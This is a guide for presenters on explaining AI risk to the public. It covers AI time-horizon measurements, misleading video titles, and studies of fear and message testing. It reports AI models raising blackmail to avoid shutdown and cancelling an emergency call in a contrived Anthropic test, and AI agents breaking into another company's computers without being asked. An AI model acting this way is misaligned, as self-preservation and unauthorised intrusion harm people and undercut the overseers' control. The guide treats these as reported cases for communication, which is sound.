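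### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A 2020 paper by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that telling people a figure is uncertain only slightly reduces their trust in the figure and its source. The paper reports five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, either as a single number or with a numerical range or a statement that the figure was uncertain. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell mostly when it was expressed in words alone. Many presenters fear that viewers will stop listening if they admit how much is uncertain, and for them "between 50 and 130 hours" is therefore a safer phrase than "it's hard to say".

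These experiments tested official statistics about the present, not forecasts about AI or a presenter telling viewers that experts disagree. Disagreement may be harder to admit without losing trust. A 2020 review of science communication research by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that telling people about a margin of error usually did no harm, but telling them about disagreement among experts often did. Hiding a real dispute would still mislead viewers, and they may well hear about it from someone else. It makes more sense to explain what experts disagree about, such as whether AI will have goals of its own, because viewers who hear only that "the experts are split" may give up on the question.

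### A worked example: the 16-hour time horizon

METR's time-horizon chart is probably the AI measurement a general audience is most likely to see. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes investors studying it for signs that the boom is speeding up or tailing off. METR gets its money mainly from private philanthropies. A presenter might mention that AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash.

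In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days. To work out where that leads, multiply by two for every doubling:

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time in months)

If the horizon doubles every four months, it will double three times in the year to spring 2027, from 16 hours to 128, or about three working weeks. If it doubles every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to early 2025, it will reach about 52 hours by then, a little over one working week. Both calculations are correct, so a presenter who shows only one is choosing how much to alarm her viewers.

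The starting point is even less certain than the doubling time. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time, because too few of them were hard enough for the best models to fail. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR's best estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". If the time horizon doubles every four months, that interval becomes 40 to 528 hours a year later.

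A 50% success rate is also a low standard. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the chart doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. At 80% success, Mythos Preview's horizon was only three or four hours. In a year, that would grow to between 24 and 32 hours if it doubled every four months, or between 10 and 13 hours if it doubled every seven.

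Marcus is right that a 50% success rate isn't good enough for most jobs, but it doesn't mean that a model has an even chance at every task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A worker who learns which tasks fall into the first group can rely on the model for those.

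The tasks are also tidier than most work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark the answers. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that they rarely involve other people, scarce resources or serious penalties for mistakes. He also thinks METR timed too few people and recruited too many of them from its own network. METR acknowledges that the times it recorded for people are probably too long, because those it hired didn't know the projects as well as a regular employee would. A new freelancer might need two hours to fix a bug that the person who wrote the program could fix in twenty minutes.

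Using figures from inside the companies, Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% success on real work only for tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Success also varies widely by type of work, which an average would hide. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs its models for users.

Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, extra length hardly affected how difficult they were for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lee's figures put GPT-4 at 4 minutes in 2023 and OpenAI's o1 at 40 minutes in late 2024, so the chart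 may exaggerate how much models improved between those dates. This isn't a reason to dismiss the recent gains, because they came on longer tasks, where each doubling is harder.

METR's November update included longer tasks, and recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a reported horizon of about a working week. The rise from two working days in spring to five by autumn fits a doubling time of four months better than one of seven, but the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between. An earlier change of tasks is somewhat reassuring, because when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models in January with a larger set, most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error.

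Starting from 40 hours, the newly reported doubling time of 3.6 months would give about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, by autumn 2027. Seven-month doubling would give about 130 hours, a little over three weeks. After confirming in METR's own post that the week refers to 50% success, a presenter could tell a general audience:

"On computer tasks that software can grade, the best AI systems now succeed about half the time at jobs that take a skilled person a week, but they do much worse at messy everyday work."

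If she wants to include a forecast, she can add, "If progress continues somewhere between its older and its recent pace, that week could become three to ten weeks by next autumn." She should cut the forecast before cutting "about half the time" or the part about everyday work.

### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers. He told an audience of creators in Berkeley about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot raised the possibility of using blackmail to keep itself running. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the video flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and by his account the video reached 10 million views.

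Spartz's "murder" probably refers to a fictional scenario that Anthropic also tested in its 2025 paper on AI blackmail. An executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the AI could cancel the call for help. Many of the models tested cancelled it. The researchers called the set-up extremely contrived and said they had seen no such behaviour in real use.

The view count doesn't measure what people believed afterwards. Viewers who watched to the end may have understood that it was a simulation. But many more people see a title than click on it, and someone scrolling past the word "murder" could easily conclude that an AI had tried to kill a real person. The title "AI models let a man die in a simulated test" would still be disturbing, and people who never click would learn from it what happened. It would probably get fewer views, and a presenter has to decide whether the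 extra views are worth the false impression.

YouTube recommends videos largely according to whether people click and how long they watch, so a new title can revive a video that failed. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed thousands of headline experiments by the news site Upworthy and found that each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%. Spartz described a far larger effect, but his was a single case without a comparison, and something else may have helped the video spread.

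A creator under this pressure can drift from a careful script one title at a time. ControlAI has promoted its message with a video called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Spartz later moved towards stories about how superhuman AI might take over, because he thinks they reach "the most primal caveman emotion". A story can explain a possibility well if the audience knows which parts have happened. The people who check a script should therefore also check the title and thumbnail, and recheck them whenever the creator changes them.

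### Matt Shumer's February 2020

Matt Shumer runs the company behind HyperWrite, an AI writing assistant. In February 2026 he published a long essay for the people in his life who don't work in AI. Il Sole 24 Ore's *'Something big is happening on Ai, like Covid'. The post goes viral* (2026) reported that the essay had more than 60 million views on social media. Fortune ran a shorter version, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). Shumer opens it by asking readers to think back to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas. He thought AI was at the same stage, before something much bigger than Covid.

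His best evidence was his own job. He would describe an app in plain English, leave the computer for four hours and come back to a finished app, usually a perfect one. Readers could treat that as testimony from someone who uses the tools all day and also sells them. He then told people in law, finance, medicine and other fields that they would have the same experience, and that no work done on a computer was safe in the medium term. In Ballantyne's terms he was trespassing, because building an app from scratch teaches you little about what a hospital or a court will let software do. He did cite a managing partner at a large law firm who used AI for hours every day, but one enthusiastic lawyer can't represent the whole profession.

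Shumer also predicted that anything AI could "kind of" do would be nearly perfect in six months. In October, after seven months of rapid improvement, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks.

Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, of the pro-technology Abundance Institute, thought the essay did real damage. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing* (2026), they called it irresponsible and argued that anyone who opens with a deadly pandemic must expect to frighten people, though they acknowledged that Shumer had since said he didn't mean to scare anyone. They would rather celebrate AI as a tool that lets ordinary people build things, and they recommended laws protecting the right to use it.

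They are right about the opening but overstate their case against the rest. They accuse Shumer of telling people to panic, but most of his advice was moderate. He told readers to try the best tools on real work, build up some savings, and be careful about new debt, and said he wasn't trying to push them into anything drastic. Their own article has the opposite fault, because it lists inspiring uses of AI but has almost nothing for an accountant who wants to know whether her job is at risk.

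Il Sole 24 Ore defended the essay with reservations. It reported sceptics' objections that companies adopt technology slowly, especially in regulated industries, and that the pandemic comparison could make people expect change too soon. But it credited Shumer with returning AI's effect on employment to the centre of the economic debate, and said neither panic nor dismissal was a good response.

The deeper problem with comparing AI to February 2020 is that everybody knows what happened next. Readers who accept the comparison also accept that disaster is coming and that doubters will soon be proved wrong, but the evidence about AI was much too weak to justify that certainty. Some readers probably started using better tools, as Shumer hoped. Others may have come away expecting to lose their jobs within weeks, although he never said they would.

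The essay also suited social media because it was personal and urgent, and it ended by asking readers to pass it on to someone they cared about. A version with ranges and caveats would probably have spread less. But Shumer could have kept the personal story and left out the comparison to the pandemic: "AI now does most of the coding I used to do. I expect it to change other office jobs too, but I don't know how quickly, and I've only seen it happen in mine."

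## Choosing which risk to put first

Even with accurate facts, a presenter has to choose whether to open with the possibility that AI kills everyone, its effect on jobs, or what chatbots may do to children and relationships. Campaigners disagree about which to put first, partly because they want different things from an audience. Someone collecting signatures needs an opening that gets people to act this week. A presenter who wants to prepare viewers for rapid change has to hold their attention and give them a fair picture of the whole subject, which may require a different opening.

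### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

A common objection to leading with extinction is that it draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this objection, and *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how public debate handles risk, quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether warnings about existential risk distract ordinary readers from AI's present harms. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, of whom 1,500 lived in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms, a third read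 about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across subjects. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but they mostly didn't. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction even rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after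 Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

Hoes and Gilardi state flatly, in their title and again in the discussion, that warnings about extinction don't distract from present harms. That is a little firmer than their results allow. In the results section, they conclude only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is fair. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

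The experiments can't settle the whole complaint, because they measured only what individual readers thought after seeing a few headlines. Critics also worry about limited newspaper space, research money and politicians' time. A parliamentary committee could spend its only hearing on AI discussing extinction, even if voters remained just as worried about biased software.

In the third experiment, participants thought existential risks were less likely than present harms but, oddly, rated the two about equally for how much they would matter if they happened. It's hard to believe that many people consider human extinction no worse than misinformation. They may have rated present harms so high that the scale left little room above them, or they may not have pictured extinction at all.

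In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", changes readers' opinions. They found little sign that it does. To check whether text could change opinions in one sitting at all, they also had 97 Americans read excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks, including one that compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. These readers ended up with a worse view of AI's effect on society. Their expectations about AI replacing human workers hardly changed, so the warnings don't seem to have made them less worried about jobs.

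The same readers became less confident that testing can make AI safe. This could be awkward for a presenter who frightens viewers and then asks them to support compulsory testing. But Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which may account for some of the change.

### Jobs and children against extinction

Even if extinction warnings do no harm to other concerns, they may be a weak way to get people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with 1,063 Americans, weighted to match the country by age, sex, region, education and how people voted in 2024. They used maximum difference scaling, a polling method that makes people choose between messages instead of rating each one. It works like this:

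1. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.
2. Each participant saw four messages picked at random. She chose the one most likely to make her act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to.
3. She did this 15 times with different sets, so she saw 60 messages in all and each of the 18 about three times.
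4. Across all participants, that makes 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 for each message.
5. For each message, the researchers can then compare how often people chose it as "most" and as "least".

The simplest score is:

score = (times chosen "most" − times chosen "least") ÷ times shown

Suppose people chose a message about jobs as "most" 1,000 times and as "least" 600 times. (These counts are invented.) Its score would be the difference, 400, divided by the 3,540 times it appeared, or about +0.11. Scores range from −1, for a message chosen as "least" every time it appeared, to +1, for one always chosen as "most". A theme's score is the average of its three messages' scores.

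The method works well for separating messages that people would otherwise all rate as "very important". In this test, jobs ranked first, children second, and existential risk last.

That ranking compares the messages with each other and doesn't show whether any of them persuaded anyone. Participants had to pick one "most" and one "least" from every set, so the scores for all 18 messages average about zero whatever people think of them. The scores could have been the same if every message had left participants cold or if every message had made them eager to sign a petition. The negative score for existential risk therefore means that people preferred the other messages, not that it put them off. To measure persuasion, the researchers would have had to show some people one message and others none, then compare what the two groups believed or did. Participants were also predicting their own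 behaviour, and far more people say they will sign a petition about AI than actually sign one.

Three messages per theme is also a small sample. Mental health scored badly largely because of one line, in which a speaker says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that line, the theme would have scored about zero. A better-written message about extinction might have raised that theme's score too, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style.

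In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the summary says it came last in every group. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. A presenter with a young audience shouldn't assume that the national ranking applies to that audience.

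Jobs were the winning theme, but although people in focus groups cared deeply about them, they rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Messages about children scored more consistently across different wordings and did well even with people who had no children. In an earlier Seismic Foundation survey, 69% of parents worried about a child forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

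Opening with children can also cause alarm. Focus group participants kept returning to two teenagers whose deaths by suicide news reports had linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues note that people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, and they recommend such stories "regardless of how common they may be". That may be good advice for a petition, but a presenter who follows it could leave parents believing that a rare tragedy is likely. She can tell the story if the family has made it public, but she should also say what nobody knows, including how often chatbots contribute to such deaths.

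### An hour on extinction at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026) report a much better result for the extinction argument in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes at Harvard in March 2026. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

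About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. One question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

The change was smaller than that sounds. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range. The median participant moved up by one range, but the mean rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

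Newcomers raised their estimates most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. The average rise among people who already knew a great deal was 3 points. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, though 10 people are too few to say much about experts. The researchers didn't ask people how much they had known until after the event, so some may have decided during the talk that they had known less than they thought.

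Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sense of greater clarity, but a fluent speaker could equally have this effect on people who don't yet know the objections. Leading researchers still disagree enormously about this probability, so someone who has just spent an hour on the subject has little reason to feel sure of a number. Greater confidence after a video isn't evidence that the presenter has prepared anyone, and some viewers should probably finish it less certain than they began.

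The poll had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the new estimates lasted. People who had just listened to Soares may also have felt some pressure to agree with him, even though the poll was anonymous. The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and before he spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

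### Why extinction came last in one study and worked in another

The two results are compatible. Trippenbach and colleagues had a cross-section of Americans choose between single sentences, while Soares had an hour with volunteers. One sentence is enough to tell people that AI could take their job, but an argument about machines that don't exist yet takes several steps, and a one-sentence version leaves most of them out.

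Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that in 2023, 59% of people agreed with that year's public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing was that other things mattered more, especially climate change. So a majority can endorse the warning when they see it alone, even though it comes last when people have to choose between risks.

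The time people spend with an argument probably matters too. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll from 2024, short written arguments for AI risk raised Americans' estimates of the risk only slightly. AI Impacts, which ran the poll, called it "small and scrappy", so it deserves little weight, but the result is consistent with the small effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines. None of these studies tested how a ten-minute video affects viewers who came for something else, which is what an outsider would most like to know.

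It also matters who ran each study. Trippenbach's employer, the Seismic Foundation, favours messages about everyday harms, and those messages came first in its test. Soares wants people to hear the extinction argument, and his survey found that hearing it is effective. Both papers disclose their methods and limits, and neither gives any reason to suspect dishonesty. But each team chose a test that suited its approach. Trippenbach's team tested single sentences, the hardest format for Soares's argument, while Soares surveyed a room full of interested people, the easiest setting for it. Hoes and Gilardi had no campaign to defend, and their result was in between, with extinction warnings having a small effect on a broad sample that still worried more about present harms.

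### Message tests after the Hugging Face break-in

All three of those studies finished before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Engagious, a consultancy that tests political messages, ran one round of focus groups in late July and another in August (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). It held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial while they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message.

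The July script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support the case for catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. A presenter who relies on AI company leaders to make the danger believable may therefore persuade only part of her audience.

For August, Engagious replaced those warnings with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. The consultancy reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says future dangers no longer sounded like scaremongering. It recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, harm to children and privacy, then telling the story of the break-in, and only then raising catastrophic risks. It also recommends ending the script with specific rules, because conservatives liked those better than the idea of "more regulation".

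This evidence is useful but thin. Engagious doesn't report any figures or the number of participants, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. Among other changes, the August version added an acknowledgement that the subject sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. (The podcaster Sophie's line about AI making people dumber would have done badly here, because users didn't think it was true of themselves.) Engagious also tested only one order, so nobody can tell whether starting with the break-in would have worked just as well.

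The break-in made participants more willing to believe in a catastrophe, but it shows only that AI agents can attack outside computers that nobody asked them to attack, and nobody was hurt. A presenter who moves straight from the break-in to extinction is relying on viewers' shock to cover a large gap in the argument. She should explain what would have to happen in between, such as AI systems becoming much more capable and people failing to shut them down, and say which of those steps experts dispute.

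Events may also explain why direct warnings have started to spread. Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic in September 2026 passed 100 million views within days (Fortune, 2026). A very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million, and another Anthropic researcher's warning in February 2026 reached about a million. According to Fortune, the argument had hardly changed, but its reach and the political climate had. Views don't measure agreement, though, and many people may have looked at Coxon's post because others were laughing at it.

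A presenter who opens with extinction should also be careful with percentages. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that a researcher's "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while ordinary people hear it like a one-in-ten chance of a plane crashing. If she quotes such a number, she needs to say immediately that it is someone's judgement and isn't based on a record of past disasters.

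### The dispute over direct and indirect messages

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigns should begin with everyday harms and use public pressure over them to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. Public anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to mandatory safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability for developers. Regulators could later apply the same powers to more dangerous systems. The paper compares this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting agenda.

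Engagious found some support for this approach. Participants backed all six policies it tested, including incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who wants those policies may not need to mention extinction.

Gabriel Alfour, who designed ControlAI's programme of briefing lawmakers, thinks this kind of reasoning has done damage. Alfour (2026) argues in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* that most people and politicians have never heard that AI might cause extinction. He describes four steps: getting someone's attention, informing them, persuading them and giving them something to do. He says persuasion is the easiest step, because people naturally care about staying alive, but AI policy groups treat it as the hard part. Experts had told ControlAI that politicians wouldn't be receptive to warnings about extinction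 and that it should discuss current issues. ControlAI raised extinction anyway, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in a little over a year, and won the support of 112 for its campaign.

A reader replied beneath the post that only about 35 of the 112 signatories sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The reader looked up five of them and found only one who had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Thirty-three MPs had backed a motion about the dangers of chatbots that didn't mention extinction. Another commenter argued that lawmakers need much less persuasion to sign a vague statement than to pass a law that would cost companies a lot of money. Alfour answered that he had meant to show the experts' warning was wrong, and had never offered the signatures as a full measure of ControlAI's effect.

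He is right that the lawmakers did not recoil, and 112 of them signed a statement that mentions extinction. But a private briefing is much more like the Harvard talk than a short clip on a phone, so his evidence doesn't show that extinction is a good opening for the public.

It is harder to establish whether people have heard the argument. Trippenbach and colleagues say that warnings about extinction had been prominent for three years without producing a mass movement, and take this as evidence that the message fails. Alfour would say that few people ever took it in. Noah Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, cites survey figures that support Alfour's view: 67% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, yet 72% worried little or not at all about it. Wilson concludes that they hadn't thought through the implications, though some may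 have done so and disagreed. Still, most of Engagious' participants had missed even the biggest AI story of the summer, so it would be unwise to assume that a general audience knows the extinction argument from a headline in 2023.

Alfour also objects to the indirect approach on grounds of honesty. He thinks that someone who works on AI policy because of extinction risk should make that abundantly clear. ControlAI has itself faced this criticism from a commenter, who accused it of exaggerating the danger of deepfakes in an earlier campaign when its real aim was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading and said that deepfakes do help people commit fraud and sexual abuse. But a real harm can still be used as a pretext, and an audience that discovers this may stop believing the presenter about the harm as well.

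Transformer takes the other side, suggesting that the petrol-bomb attack on Altman's home may have been a foreseeable result of warning of existential risk before building a broad movement that could turn anger into political action. One attack can't establish that, but the argument gives campaigners a reason to build such a movement early.

For a campaigner, the indirect approach can fail by stopping too soon. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that it might produce only parental controls or age limits on chatbots, which would calm the public without giving regulators any power over dangerous systems. For a presenter, the problem is that it can prepare viewers for one kind of change but not another. Someone might watch a year of good videos about AI and office work, and use them to talk to her employer and learn new tools. If she then reads that hundreds of AI agents have broken into a company,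 and that some of the people who build them are afraid of losing control, nothing she has learned will help her judge whether that is serious, and the loudest people may be the only ones explaining it that week.

### Choosing an opening

A presenter can open with one risk and still discuss the others. In a short clip, where she has time for only one idea, a concrete subject is safer. She should pick something her viewers don't already know, so simply telling them that AI may take jobs isn't enough. With half an hour, or a series, she has time to make the extinction argument properly and let someone object to it, but she may lose some viewers if she begins there, because many avoid frightening material. If her audience has asked about extinction, though, starting with jobs would look evasive.

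Whatever comes first, she should say early on where the video is going. The biology presenter planning a video about agents and work might begin:

"This summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers without being told to. I'll start with what software like this can already do in an office. Then I'll explain why some of the people who build it think it could eventually kill us all, and why other experts think they're wrong."

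Viewers who came for the part about work get it first. They also learn within half a minute that a much larger claim is coming and that experts dispute it, so nobody can fairly accuse her of using the subject of jobs just to draw them in.

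## Raising concern without panic or fatalism

A viewer who hears that AI could eventually kill everybody might write to her representative. Or she might close the video and try not to think about it, or decide that nothing anybody does will make a difference. Even an accurate video can produce this fatalism. Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly to get people to brush their teeth, quit smoking or get vaccinated, and they still disagree about how well such messages work.

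### How people respond to a frightening message

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model, which *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes as one of the most widely applied theories of fear in communication. It works like this:

1. A person judges the threat. She considers how bad the danger is (severity) and how likely it is to affect her (susceptibility). If it seems trivial or remote, she loses interest and the process stops.
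2. If the threat seems serious, she becomes afraid and judges efficacy. She considers whether the suggested response would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. If efficacy seems high, she tries to control the danger, for example by booking the vaccination. If it seems low, she tries to control her fear instead. She may deny the danger, avoid the subject or get angry with whoever raised it.

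Fatalism fits the model only loosely. A fatalist judges the threat to be high and efficacy to be low, but doesn't deny the danger and may talk about it constantly.

Suppose a presenter writes two versions of a message about AI. Both begin:

"AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers this summer. Some people who build these systems say they may not be able to control much more powerful ones."

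The gloomy version continues, "The companies are racing each other, and no government is going to stop them. By the time most people notice, it will be too late."

The other version continues, "OpenAI has paused training twice since then, so companies can stop when they choose to. Governments are still arguing about when to require them to stop. If you want a say, you can ask your representative whether AI companies should have to report break-ins like this one, though one letter won't settle the question."

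Both versions describe the same threat. The gloomy version gives viewers no response to consider, so the model predicts that many frightened viewers will deny the danger or avoid the subject. It is also less accurate, because it presents two guesses about the future as facts. The other version offers something most people could do and a reason to think companies can change course. Its last sentence weakens the appeal a little, but implying that one letter could prevent a catastrophe would mislead people.

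### What experiments on fear have found

In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students one of three lectures on dental hygiene. A week later, the mildest lecture had produced a net improvement in 36% of students, and the most frightening in 8%. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions Janis and Feshbach identified: not paying attention, becoming aggressive towards the speaker, and avoiding or playing down the message afterwards.

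Later studies gave more support to the use of fear. The largest review, published in 2015 by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined 127 articles with more than 27,000 participants. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move somebody in the middle of a line of 100 people up about 11 places. The messages worked better when they recommended doing something once rather than repeatedly, and when they told people that they could take the recommended action or that it would help. They had some effect even without that reassurance. The reviewers found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

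Individual messages can still backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened people's false belief that vaccines cause autism. An average over hundreds of samples can easily hide a case like that, so Tannenbaum's result doesn't guarantee that any particular AI video is harmless.

Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had applied a much stricter test in 2013. They accepted only the handful of experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Kok and others later argued that fear works only in very rare cases, and several researchers published objections. Health organisations disagree too, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. The US Centers for Disease Control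 and Prevention favours frightening messages, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as success. Tannenbaum's average combines attitudes, intentions and behaviour, whereas Peters and his co-authors counted only behaviour, which left them few studies. Both reviews could be right if fear changes what people think more easily than what they do. Research on vaccines fits that explanation. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles and reports that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and in it adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people were vaccinated against tetanus.

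Climate change is a closer comparison to AI, because no individual can prevent it. A 2024 study by Madalina Vlasceanu and an international team tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a set of gloomy facts about the effects of climate change, which raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other approach. Participants could also have real trees planted by working through tedious pages of numbers. None of the 11 approaches got people to do more of this work, and several got them to do less.

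A creator who judged the gloomy text by how many people wanted to share it would have called it a success. That should worry anyone who makes videos about AI, because platforms count shares automatically but have no measure equivalent to the tedious pages of numbers.

### How far the findings apply to AI

The health findings probably apply best to AI risks that people can reduce themselves, such as fraud using a cloned voice. A warning about this kind of fraud can follow a frightening example with a simple precaution, much as a vaccination leaflet does.

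A smoker can quit, and doctors know that quitting helps. Loss of control of AI is different because no private citizen can make an advanced AI system safe, and experts disagree about which laws would. A presenter can make viewers confident that they are able to sign a petition, but can't honestly make them as confident that signing it will work.

Collective efficacy, the belief that people can succeed together, matters more for such a risk. A viewer may reasonably think that her own signature would make almost no difference but that a million signatures would matter. The original model includes little about this belief, and researchers had no need to measure it in most health experiments.

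A frightening video about AI will probably change how viewers talk about the subject more than what they do about it, judging by how few participants in Battiston and colleagues' study followed through on their petitions.

### Do people reject extinction warnings because they fear death?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue against extinction messages using terror management theory, a psychological theory that Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people cope with knowing they will die by holding on to beliefs and groups that will outlast them, such as a religion or a nation. A reminder of death should make them defend those beliefs more strongly. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message like "everyone dies" triggers these defences, and that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with it.

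In a typical experiment from 1994, American students wrote about either their own death or watching television. They then read one essay praising the United States and another criticising it. Students who had written about death more strongly preferred the author who praised the country. A 2010 review of 277 experiments found a fairly large average effect, but such averages tend to be too high when researchers publish only their successful experiments.

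Researchers have had trouble repeating the result. In the Many Labs 4 project, 17 laboratories repeated the 1994 experiment, some using a procedure the original researchers had advised on. With 1,550 participants, they found no effect under either procedure. Defenders of the theory objected to an earlier analysis because it included laboratories with too few participants. Bjørn Sætrevik and Hallgeir Sjåstad also found no effect in two Norwegian experiments. The theory may still hold under conditions nobody has identified, but it is too uncertain to guide how a presenter should talk about AI.

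Trippenbach and colleagues' own examples also count against their explanation. They report that news about teenagers' suicides brought an extraordinary rise in searches about AI, and few subjects remind a parent of death more forcefully. They also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion and policy. They say it succeeded because many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That is sensible, but it means the obstacle is that AI takeover is unfamiliar, and a presenter can make it more familiar.

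The direct evidence doesn't show that people reject extinction warnings wholesale either. Such warnings made both Hoes and Gilardi's readers and Soares's Harvard audience take the danger more seriously. But those people had agreed to read or listen. Many others would rather not spend their evening thinking about death, which is enough to explain why they scroll past.

### Fear and distress among young people

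About a third of Generation Z already say AI makes them angry, and nearly half say it makes them afraid, according to Gallup findings reported by Fortune (2026). Gallup's Zach Hrynowski partly blamed the shrinking job market and said the oldest members of the generation were the angriest. Fortune added that 43% of recent graduates were in jobs that required less education than they had.

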